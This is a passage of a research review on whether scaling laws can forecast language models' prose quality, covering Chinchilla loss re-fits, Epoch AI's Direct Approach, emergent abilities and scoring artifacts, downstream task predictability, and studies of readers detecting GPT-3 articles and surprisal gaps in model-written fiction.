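| Use of the extra compute | Loss with Hoffmann's constants | Loss with the re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| None (Chinchilla) | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the tokens | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| About 3.2 times each | 1.865 | 1.921 |

Hoffmann's constants imply that all the new compute should go into data, which contradicts the paper's two other methods. With the re-fit, an even split between data and model size is best, and the ideal ratio is close to the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The correction supports their practical advice, but it also lowers the predicted gain for ten times the compute from 0.072 nats to 0.053.

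Even a formula that fits its data well can be inaccurate outside the range of that data. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a newer one on several collections of training runs. On one of them, the error of Hoffmann's formula rose from 0.77 within the fitted range to 2.46 for the most distant predictions. The newer formula's error was only 0.41 within the range, but almost as high as Hoffmann's for the most distant predictions, at 2.32. The models of the next two years are also far outside the range of Hoffmann's data. Apart from Chinchilla and Gopher, Hoffmann's largest model had 16 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses three times as many for every token.

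### From loss to the length of text that can fool a judge

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to interpret the excess loss, a method Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how probable every next token is for human writers and for the model. The judge reads a text that is equally likely to come from either and has to decide which one wrote it.

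Each token gives some evidence about whether a human or the model wrote the text. If human writers would choose a token with probability 0.20 and the model assigns it probability 0.16, the token raises the odds of a human author by a factor of 1.25. Multiplying the factors for all the tokens gives how much the whole text changes the odds, and adding their natural logarithms gives the same evidence in nats. In human text, the average evidence per token is the model's loss minus the loss of a perfect predictor. This is the excess loss if E really is the perfect predictor's loss.

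The judge needs ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, of evidence to reach odds of 9 to 1. With Hoffmann's constants, Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.247 nats per token, so the judge needs about 9 tokens on average. For a model trained with ten times the compute, the judge needs about 13. Barnett and Besiroglu's full calculation also allows for the judge reaching the wrong verdict one time in ten, which lowers the averages to about 7 and 10 tokens.

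The table applies the simple division to GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two more models without mixture-of-experts layers. It treats both as if their developers had used Chinchilla's text mix and tokenizer, so it shows only roughly how the measure changes with scale.

| Model | Excess loss, Hoffmann's constants | Tokens the judge needs | Excess loss, re-fit | Tokens the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
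| GPT-3 | 0.312 | 7 | 0.191 | 11 |
| Chinchilla | 0.247 | 9 | 0.157 | 14 |
| Chinchilla with ten times the compute | 0.175 | 13 | 0.104 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.128 | 17 | 0.075 | 29 |

Progress on this measure is slow. Starting from Chinchilla, a developer would need about 100 times the compute to double the amount of text the judge needs, or about 50 times according to the re-fit. If compute grows 6-fold to 25-fold over two years, the judge will need 1.3 to 1.8 times as much text by the end. Better training methods would raise that figure further, since the formula covers only the gains from scaling up a fixed recipe.

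Human judges need much more text than an ideal judge, because they don't know the exact probabilities and overlook most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people learn from each token at a fixed fraction of the ideal rate, and call the ideal rate divided by the human rate the slowdown factor. No reliable measurements of it existed, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. The median estimate was 53, and the middle 70 percent of the distribution ran from about 10 to 290. At the median, a human judge would need about 470 tokens (340 words) to identify Chinchilla's writing, and about 670 tokens (480 words) after the tenfold increase in compute.

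The same calculation gives about 270 words for GPT-3. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that readers had trouble identifying its 200-word news articles as machine-written, but it only weakly supports the method. The range of slowdown factors is so wide that the estimate could be anywhere from 50 to nearly 1,500 words, and the people polled in 2023 may well have known about the trouble readers had.

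Barnett and Besiroglu also described an experiment that could measure the slowdown factor directly. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop as soon as they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it. The experimenters would then compare the number of words uncovered with the number an ideal judge needs. The experiment would also test the method's assumption that the factor stays constant as models improve. The factor could fall if a better model's remaining mistakes are easy for people to notice, or rise if they are too subtle for people to see.

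### The forecast from the Direct Approach

Epoch AI used the method in a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It assumed that a model could probably do transformative scientific work if an expert would have to read at least an entire scientific paper to distinguish the model's writing from a human scientist's. The required length was very uncertain, with an 80 percent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Epoch AI combined the resulting compute requirement with projections of spending, chip performance and algorithmic progress. The current version gives a 57 percent probability of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI presents the forecast as an extrapolation of trends, not as its authors' overall view.

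The compute requirement is very sensitive to the scaling law. Epoch AI estimates the length of an average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens. With a slowdown factor of 53, a human judge would need that much text once the excess loss had fallen to about 0.021 nats. The two sets of constants give very different requirements for such a model:

| | Hoffmann's constants | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in FLOP | about 5 × 10³⁰ | about 5 × 10²⁸ |
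| Compute relative to Grok 4 | 10,000 times | 100 times |
| Training tokens | about 19,000 trillion | about 330 trillion |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would take nearly six years to get from Grok 4's compute to the first figure and just under three to reach the second. The first would require about 60 times the estimated stock of usable human text, and the second slightly more than the whole stock. Two fits of the same formula to largely the same training runs therefore give estimates that differ a hundredfold for the compute needed to produce a paper-length imitation of human writing.

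### Why a lower loss may not mean better prose

The calculation assumes that E is the true unpredictability of human text, but E is a fitted constant that also includes anything this type of model could never learn, however large it became. If the true value were 0.05 nats lower than the fitted one, a difference of less than two standard errors in the re-fit, the excess loss could never fall below 0.05 nats. An ideal judge would then never need more than about 44 tokens to identify the model, and a human judge with a slowdown factor of 53 could always identify it within about 1,700 words. On a chart of loss against compute, this case would be hard to distinguish from one in which the model eventually becomes indistinguishable from a human writer.

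The constants are also specific to the mixture of text used for training. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 45 percent of their training data from a general web collection, 30 percent from books, 10 percent from news, 10 percent from a second web collection, and the rest from code and Wikipedia. A model that matched this mixture perfectly would write like a random page from it. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a model indistinguishable from human experts must be at least as competent as they are. That is reasonable if the model is compared with good writers, but a model could be indistinguishable from the average web page without writing well. They also note that a highly competent model can still be easy to tell apart from a human.

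The law also describes base models, but most people read text from post-trained ones. Anand and colleagues found that post-training moves a model's writing away from human text, so a chatbot's text could be easier to identify as machine-written than its predecessor's, even if its base model has a lower loss.

Researchers also measure the loss on human text, while a reader sees text from the model. Suppose that human writers use a certain nonsensical word once in a million words, and that a model gives it a probability of 1 percent at every step but otherwise matches them perfectly. The word almost never comes up in human text, so the mistake adds only about 0.01 nats to the loss. By the method's simple division, a judge would need about 220 tokens to tell the model from a human. But the model's own writing contains the word about once in every 100 tokens, and a single occurrence raises the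 odds of a machine author ten-thousandfold. Barnett and Besiroglu's derivation distinguishes between judging human text and judging model text, but only the human case follows from the loss. In practice, a model's mistakes also become part of the text it continues, which never happens when researchers measure its loss on human writing.

Finally, since loss counts every token equally, the few choices that make a story memorable barely affect it. Suppose a 1,000-token story depends on ten such choices, such as a turn in the plot or the image in the last line. If a new model gave each of them 2.7 times as much probability as the old one did, that would lower its loss on the story by only 0.01 nats per token. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 nats per token, and all of that could come from the other 990 tokens.

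### Data quality and learned predictors

Hoffmann's formula counts tokens without regard to what they contain. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a variable Q for the quality of the data:

L(N,D,Q) = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Q is 1 for clean data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse. In the simplest version, it is the share of tokens that are not corrupted, so a dataset with 10 percent corrupted tokens has a Q of 0.9. The exponent γ, which researchers estimate from experiments, determines how much the corruption matters. Subramanyam and colleagues trained models for translation and next-token prediction on three amounts of data, with seven levels of quality created by adding noise. The loss changed predictably with Q and rose little under moderate corruption. The usable amount of data fell less than proportionally, so corrupting a tenth of the tokens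 did less harm than removing a tenth of them. With Hoffmann's constants, removing a tenth of Chinchilla's training tokens would raise its loss by only about 0.005 nats.

This kind of quality has little to do with good writing. Clean but dull product descriptions and excellent essays would both have a Q of 1. The formula can help a developer decide how much to spend on cleaning data, but not which authors a model should learn from. Quality in a broader sense may also change the best balance between model size and data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that developers with better data should use fewer tokens per parameter.

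Hu and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from past training runs how performance develops. They used 144 runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. Their predictor uses a model's scores from the first fifth of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens to forecast the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points. The standard method, which estimates each score from the average loss, had an error of 3.56 points even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss.

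They also trained one version of the predictor that received the average probability instead of the individual ones, and another that received only the past scores and so had no information about the loss. On eight of the ten benchmarks that they report separately, the version with the average did worse than the one with only the past scores. The individual probabilities helped on all ten. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the predictor's error was 0.5 points with the individual probabilities, 0.9 with only the past scores and 1.8 with the average.

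These results support the objection that averaging hides useful information, though the tasks have right and wrong answers and the largest model tested had 12 billion parameters. The individual probabilities might also help forecast prose quality. To test this, researchers would need readers to rate writing samples from successive stages of many training runs, rather than use automatic scores, which Hu and colleagues could collect from public models.

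## Whether abilities improve gradually or suddenly

A model's loss falls smoothly as its developer adds compute, but some abilities seem to appear all at once. If good long-form writing is one of them, a model could write good stories after several generations that wrote poor ones, with little warning in the earlier scores. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps are real and how many come from the way they score the models.

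### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores for such an ability are no better than guessing until training compute passes a certain amount, and then rise well above chance. A forecaster who had only the smaller models' scores would see a flat trend and fail to predict the rise.

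On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores began to climb with the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models began to improve at about 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues found that the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2 percent of three-digit additions right. The MMLU exam shows a similar pattern. A Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters scored about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing, while the full model, with 70 billion, scored 67.6 percent.

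When scores stay flat as models grow, researchers can also mistake the cause. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design and suggested training one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design, once its developers raised the compute to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's.

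Some of the suddenness comes from gaps in compute between the models. The two largest Chinchilla models in these charts differ 66-fold in compute, and the two largest GPT-3 models differ 14-fold. A steep but gradual improvement within such a gap looks like a single jump. Compute for the largest models may grow 6- to 25-fold in two years, so an equally steep improvement could occur between one generation that readers see and the next.

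The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, perhaps because of better data or changes in design. Forecasters therefore can't assume that an ability will appear at the same amount of compute in different families of models.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of score. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and successive models get each digit right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. But if a test accepts only perfect answers, the models score 3, 17 and 59 percent. In general, if a model gets each token right with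 probability p and the answer has L tokens, the share of perfect answers is about p to the power L. This assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false, though the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

Multiple-choice scoring can hide progress in a similar way. If a model's probability for the correct one of two answers rises from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.55, its score on that question goes from 0 to 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and 1, improves at every step, falling from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20.

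Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how it is measured, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, performance jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They also gave the models more questions and found that even the smallest did better than chance. The original tests had been too short to detect such low success rates.

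Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the claims. That share alone would be weak evidence if most of the tasks used those two scores. But LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they rescored its answers with the Brier score. They also made steady progress look sudden on purpose. A small network for reconstructing images improved steadily as it grew, but it seemed to improve suddenly when they counted only the images it reconstructed to within a fixed error.

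These results make it likely that many of the reported jumps came from the way the tasks were scored. They don't show that language models never improve suddenly, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they aren't claiming that. A smooth score found afterwards also doesn't give forecasters a prediction. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks improved even while the ordinary scores were flat, but they couldn't tell from the loss when those scores would begin to rise. In the multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers diverged only beyond a certain model size.

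The evidence is mixed on whether giving partial credit removes the jumps. Wei and colleagues found that the jumps on three tasks remained with scores that reward partly correct answers, such as ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. However, Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that one version of ROUGE drops sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly.

### Sudden drops in the loss

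All-or-nothing scoring can't explain a sudden drop in the loss, because the loss falls with every small gain in the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such drops in small models trained on ten algorithmic tasks, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of the tasks, the best loss at each level of compute improved slowly or not at all over a wide range of compute, then fell quickly.

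The models had been learning useful steps before the drop. When learning to add numbers, for example, they had begun to work out the digit to carry, although this did not yet improve their answers. When Naidu and colleagues erased the carry from the internal calculations of a model that had mastered 16-bit addition, its loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03. Erasing random information had almost no effect.

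Each of these models learned a single task, whereas a model trained on web text learns many skills at once. Naidu and colleagues suggest that a smooth overall loss could be the average of many sudden improvements at different points. If so, a particular writing skill, such as keeping track of what each character knows, could improve suddenly even when the loss curve is smooth.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in word use rather than arithmetic. Several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time, which makes a scoring artifact less likely. However, the models were small, and word length is a poor measure of good writing.

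### A story of 60 sentences

The argument about scoring applies to fiction. Suppose a model makes a continuity error, such as giving a character's sister a new name, with probability e in each sentence. If the errors are independent, a 60-sentence story has no such errors with probability (1−e)^60.

| Error rate per sentence | Average errors per story | Stories without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.8 | 0.7% |
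| 4% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.25% | 0.15 | 86% |

The error rate halves from each row to the next, while the share of clean stories rises by 8, 21, 25, 19 and then 12 points. A reader who judges whole stories might well conclude that the model suddenly learned to keep a plot straight somewhere between an error rate of 4 percent and 1 percent, although an editor who counts the errors would see the same proportional improvement throughout.

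Small samples make the change look even more abrupt. Someone who reads ten stories from the model with the 8 percent error rate has a 93 percent chance of finding errors in all ten, and may conclude that the model can't write a clean story.

How much compute it takes to halve the error rate is an open question. In Hoffmann's formula, the excess loss drops by almost 30 percent with ten times the compute. If continuity errors fall in proportion to that loss, halving them would take about 100 times the compute. With 6 to 25 times the compute, a model's error rate would fall from 2 percent to between 1.5 and 1.2 percent, and its share of clean stories would rise from 30 percent to between 40 and 47 percent. Regular readers would probably notice the improvement, but it would hardly look like a new ability.

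The apparent jump comes later for longer texts. The error rate per sentence has to fall to about 1.15 percent for half of all 60-sentence stories to be free of errors, and to about 0.115 percent for half of all 600-sentence texts. The same model could therefore seem reliable to people who ask for short stories but unreliable to those who ask for novellas.

Continuity errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that gets a name wrong, for example, may keep using the wrong name. If errors came in groups of three sentences, a 2 percent error rate would leave about 67 percent of 60-sentence stories error-free instead of 30 percent. Errors may also become more frequent as a story goes on, since each new sentence has more earlier facts to contradict. If the error rate rose steadily from zero to 4 percent over 60 sentences, about 30 percent of stories would still be error-free. If it kept rising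 at the same pace to sentence 120, less than 1 percent of the longer stories would be error-free, compared with 9 percent at a constant rate of 2 percent. If some plots are easier than others, the easy ones would become error-free first, and the overall share of error-free stories would rise more gradually.

### What OpenAI predicted before GPT-4 was finished

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions the company made before it finished training the model. The first was for the final loss on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant term to smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss matched it closely.

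The second prediction was for HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short programs and a computer checks whether they work. Here the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

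OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate across problems rather than the pass rate itself, which largely removes the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. For the shares of clean stories in the table above, the negative logarithms are 5.0, 2.4, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, almost exactly the average number of errors in each case. These values fall steadily enough to extrapolate. But the logarithm is usable only if every model succeeds at least occasionally, so OpenAI restricted the method to problems that each model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. To do the same for stories, a developer would need many samples from weak models and people to read them all.

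Both predictions were about code. OpenAI noted that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, its earlier models had become less accurate as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The GPT-4 Technical Report does not include an advance prediction for prose, but some of its exam results involve writing. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom tenth of test takers and its successor GPT-4 around the top tenth. Yet both models got 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exams in English language and English literature. These scales are coarse, and the Advanced Placement grades combine essays with multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4's writing could have improved without changing the grade. In a blind comparison, people preferred GPT-4's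 response to GPT-3.5's on 70.2 percent of 5,214 user prompts, but they judged whether it was what the user would have wanted, which covers much more than prose. How much progress a forecaster would have seen therefore depends on whether they tracked essay grades or user preference.

### How often task scores follow the loss

OpenAI's success in forecasting HumanEval scores may not be typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text. Lourie and colleagues checked whether the scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, since a forecaster can extend a straight line to larger models. The scores followed the line closely on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent.

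The other 28 tasks were irregular. On some, scores got worse as models improved at predicting text, and on others they changed direction. Some tasks had scores that scattered widely around the trend or showed no trend. Others had scores that followed an S-shaped curve, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling. The share of clean stories in the 60-sentence example follows the same kind of curve. It is hard to tell from the early points on such a curve where the steep part begins.

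The choice of text for measuring the loss also affected the results. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two different web collections followed the same line on HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations. When they measured it on computer code, one collection appeared clearly better. On a test of questions within a conversation, the same change reversed which collection's models seemed to improve faster. This matters for prose because two models could rank differently by their loss on general web pages than by their loss on novels.

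Details of the test can matter just as much. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre's group and a second group had used, and highlighted three on which the trends differed. On a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in the other's, which gave the models a different number of answer choices.

The 39 percent figure applies to these tasks and models, and it could be higher in other conditions. One task seemed to have no trend in the second group's results only because the models' losses were too similar, and a trend appeared over the wider range of losses in Gadre's data. Lourie and colleagues also expect that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

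### Newer methods of prediction

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, replace the loss on general text with measurements on worked solutions to the kind of problem on which they want to predict performance. The model reads a solution without writing anything, and the researchers record its prediction at each token. From these predictions they calculate ten quantities, such as how uncertain the model is and whether the solution's next token is the model's first choice. They average each quantity in eight ways, some giving more weight to rare words or uncertain positions, and combine the resulting 80 measures into one score.

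Tests of the method covered 18 models and six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The solutions came from three strong open-weight models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the predicted order of the models matched the true order exactly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Predictor | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
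| Best single measure | 0.54 |
| Combination of three measures | 0.78 |
| Combination of all 80 | 0.81 |

The measures were chosen using four benchmarks and tested on the other two, so the high correlations don't come simply from fitting the answers. When only one measure was allowed, the most frequent choice was how often the model's first guess matched the solution, with extra weight on rare words. This is further evidence that the ordinary loss hides useful information.

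In another test, Patel and colleagues used models with 4 million to 90 million parameters to rank 25 training collections for a model with 1 billion. Their ranking was as good as one from direct tests and took about a ten-thousandth of the compute. They also predicted accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods. Compute for the largest models may grow that much in two years, though growth within one training run is easier to predict than a change from one generation to the next.

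Hu and colleagues also tested whether their predictor could identify the better of competing ways to train a model. It was right 76.6 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for the standard method. The standard method's errors were about four times larger for unfamiliar families of models than for new runs of familiar ones, so an old trend may be less reliable when applied to a new design.

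In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied whether very small models can reveal a scaling law for the loss. They fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't find a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need a longer search because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

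Some apparent failures of scaling laws may therefore be failures of tuning. But small errors compound as the law extends to larger models, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 180 times as many parameters for each token as the largest model in these experiments. The experiments also predict loss rather than task scores. To connect the two, the researchers rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same abilities. Two such models should write equally well before post-training, but a forecaster still wouldn't know how well.

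### Predicting prose without an agreed score

Each of these methods needs a target that researchers can measure in many models. HumanEval tests whether programs work, and the benchmarks have correct answers, but there is no agreed equivalent for prose. An automatic judge that already gives machine stories full marks can't score better ones any higher.

Patel's method could in principle use admired stories in place of worked solutions, with extra weight on unusual words. But the researchers chose their measures by comparing them with benchmark accuracy, so for fiction they would need readers' ratings of writing by many models instead. A model that gives a low probability to an author's next sentence may also be able to write a different one that is just as good. This is less of a problem for solutions to mathematics problems.

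For now, the practical approach is to measure the parts of good writing that people can count, such as continuity errors. A developer could train a series of models in the same way, including post-training, ask each for 100 stories of 60 sentences, and have readers mark the errors. If a model made errors in 8 percent of its sentences, readers would find about 480, enough to estimate the rate to within about a tenth of its value if the errors are independent. Probably at most one of the 100 stories would have no errors, so the share of error-free stories would be almost useless for measuring the model's progress. The developer could then extrapolate the error rate and calculate when error-free stories of a given length should become common.

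Counting errors would work best for fluency and coherence, where the errors are grammatical slips and contradictions. A steady fall in either could look like a sudden improvement to someone who judges only whole texts. Originality and literary merit are much harder to break down. A story can have no identifiable errors and still be dull, and there is nothing obvious to count that would show stories becoming more interesting. Researchers can only find out whether scale improves these qualities gradually, suddenly or not at all by having readers judge finished stories.

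## Experiments that separate the effect of scale from the effect of later training

Scale and later training usually change together from one release to the next. Researchers can separate their effects by comparing models of different sizes that share a design, or by changing the later training of one model at a fixed size. Only some of these experiments use human readers.

### Spotting GPT-3's news articles

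When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it tested whether readers could tell the model's news articles from human ones, and ran the same test on seven smaller versions. All eight were base models, so post-training played no part in the differences between them.

OpenAI took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the website newser.com, and each model wrote an article of about 200 words for each one. The human articles averaged 215 words. The prompt contained three earlier news articles, because without them GPT-3 often responded to the opening of an article as if it were a tweet. About 80 people in the United States judged each model's articles. For each title, they saw either the human article or the model's and chose one of five answers ranging from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Accuracy in the table is the share of correct answers, excluding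 "I don't know", and guessing would give 50 percent. OpenAI also tested a deliberately bad model to check that participants were paying attention.

| Model | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model, 160 million parameters | 86% | 83–90% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% | 72–80% |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 60% | 56–63% |
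| 13 billion parameters | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion parameters | 52% | 49–54% |

Readers' accuracy fell by 24 points as the models became 1,400 times larger, but the decline was uneven. For the three models between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy was 61, 68 and 62 percent. It fell by only three points between the 13 billion and 175 billion parameter models, and their confidence intervals overlap. By then readers were close to guessing, so the test had little room left to show further improvement.

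OpenAI repeated the test with 12 Reuters articles and GPT-3's versions of them, which averaged 498 words. Readers were again right 52 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the deliberately bad model. This counts against the Direct Approach's central estimate that people would need about 270 words to identify GPT-3's writing, since these readers couldn't reliably do so with almost twice as many.

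The result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that by 2020 model size alone was enough for short news articles to pass as human-written with ordinary readers. News has a standard structure and a neutral tone, and readers can easily miss the most likely giveaway, a factual error, unless they look it up. The test didn't measure how good the articles were.

### The uncertainty gap in fiction

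Fiction writers have more freedom than reporters to choose what comes next. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) measures how much of that freedom language models use. It covers 28 open-weight models from six families (OLMo, Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi), with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most families include a base model and an "instruct" version, post-trained to follow instructions. Some also include a "thinking" version, trained to reason at length before it answers.

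The human stories were published in *The New Yorker* between 2010 and 2019 or came from Tell-Me-A-Story, a collection that skilled writers produced in workshops. A model received a story up to a given point and wrote a continuation with as many tokens as the author's next sentence. Sui then used the same model to calculate the average surprise per token of both versions, and repeated this throughout the story. For the base version of OLMo-2 7B on *New Yorker* stories, the surprise was about 1.1 nats for the model's continuations and 2.4 for the authors' sentences, a ratio of about 2.2. Across all the models and both collections, the ratio ranged from 2.03 to 3.90.

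Much of this gap arises because each model scores its own writing. Suppose one writer ends a certain kind of sentence with "dusk" nine times in ten and "evening" once, while another does the reverse. The two are equally predictable. But a model that has learned the first writer's habits exactly has an average surprise of 0.33 nats at the first writer's word and 2.08 at the second's, a ratio of more than six. A high ratio may therefore simply mean that people's habits differ from the model's.

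To check for this, Sui had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct score the human originals and sentences by four other post-trained models. The human sentences were still more surprising than every model's, but the ratio dropped to between 1.02 and 1.16. The claim that human fiction is two to four times as surprising as the models' fiction therefore holds only when each model scores both its own sentences and the human ones.

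Sui puts more weight on how much the earlier story helps to predict a sentence, measured as the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens with the earlier story as context, minus the average without it. A high value means that the sentence follows closely from what came before, as a stock phrase or an obvious next step in the plot would. The models' sentences scored 1.44 to 2.60 nats per token higher than the human authors' sentences. This gap also shrank with the outside scorer, from between 1.5 and 2.2 nats to between 0.4 and 0.8 for the four models in the check. The remaining difference is still clear and supports the common complaint that machine-written stories develop predictably.

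The gap was also larger for fiction than for the other two genres Sui compared. With eight smaller post-trained models, it was 2.15 nats for amateur fiction, 1.73 for news and 1.71 for student essays. The plain surprise ratios were nearly the same for all three.

### Size and post-training on the same scale

Three of the families contain models of different sizes, so the same measure can show the effects of both size and post-training. The table gives the results for *New Yorker* stories, with each model scoring its own sentences. The gap, in nats, is the surprisal of the author's sentence minus that of the model's sentence.

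| Family, smallest to largest | Base: ratio | Base: gap in nats | Instruct: ratio | Instruct: gap in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 to 32 billion | 2.18 → 2.15 | 1.29 → 1.16 | 3.01 → 2.32 | 1.79 → 1.26 |
| OLMo-3, 7 to 32 billion | 2.20 → 2.15 | 1.37 → 1.24 | 3.30 → 2.99 | 2.08 → 1.72 |
| Gemma-3, 4 to 27 billion | 2.21 → 2.33 | 1.36 → 1.27 | 3.90 → 3.60 | 2.18 → 1.87 |

In all three families, a base model five to seven times larger came slightly closer to human fiction, with the gap in nats narrowing by 7 to 10 percent. Sui concludes from the ratios that size has little effect on the base models, but the ratios don't show this narrowing because both numbers in them fall. A larger base model predicts human sentences better and also writes sentences that it finds more predictable.

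Post-training had a much larger effect. At the smallest size in each family, it widened the gap by 0.5 to 0.8 nats, whereas the gap was only about 0.1 nats narrower in the larger base models. Post-training widened the gap less in the largest models, by 0.10 nats instead of 0.50 in OLMo-2, 0.48 instead of 0.71 in OLMo-3, and 0.60 instead of 0.82 in Gemma-3. If this continued, post-training would widen the gap less as models grew.

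Size may not be the reason. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo models come from later releases than the 7-billion ones, so their developer may also have changed the post-training. In Gemma-3, the instruct ratio fell from 3.90 at 4 billion parameters to 3.29 at 12 billion, then rose to 3.60 at 27 billion. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total.

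The narrowing can be measured without comparing models with people. A model's average surprisal on its own sentences indicates how many likely choices it has for each token, and post-training lowered it in nine of the eleven models that have both base and post-trained versions. For Gemma-3 4B, it fell from 1.14 nats to 0.76, or from about three equally likely choices per token to about two. It rose slightly in Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral-Small 24B, so post-training doesn't always make a model's writing more predictable.

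### Whether surprise measures quality

A page of random words would score high on surprise under any model, so more surprise can't always mean better writing. Sui tested the connection with an automatic scorer that other researchers had trained on experts' preferences in creative writing. The average rank correlation between surprise and quality was 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for machine ones. The higher figure accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in rank. For the human text in *The New Yorker*, the correlation was 0.02. Sui suggests that these stories are already near the best level of surprise, but the scorer may be unable to rank very good fiction.

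For the workshop stories, most models gave a curve that peaked at high but not extreme levels of surprise. An experiment with temperature is consistent with this. Raising the temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, but going from 1.0 to 1.5 barely changed the gap in surprise for three of the four models. The gap disappeared for the fourth, Llama-3.1 8B, but only because its text became incoherent. A developer could therefore close the gap and end up with worse stories.

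### How preference training produces mode collapse

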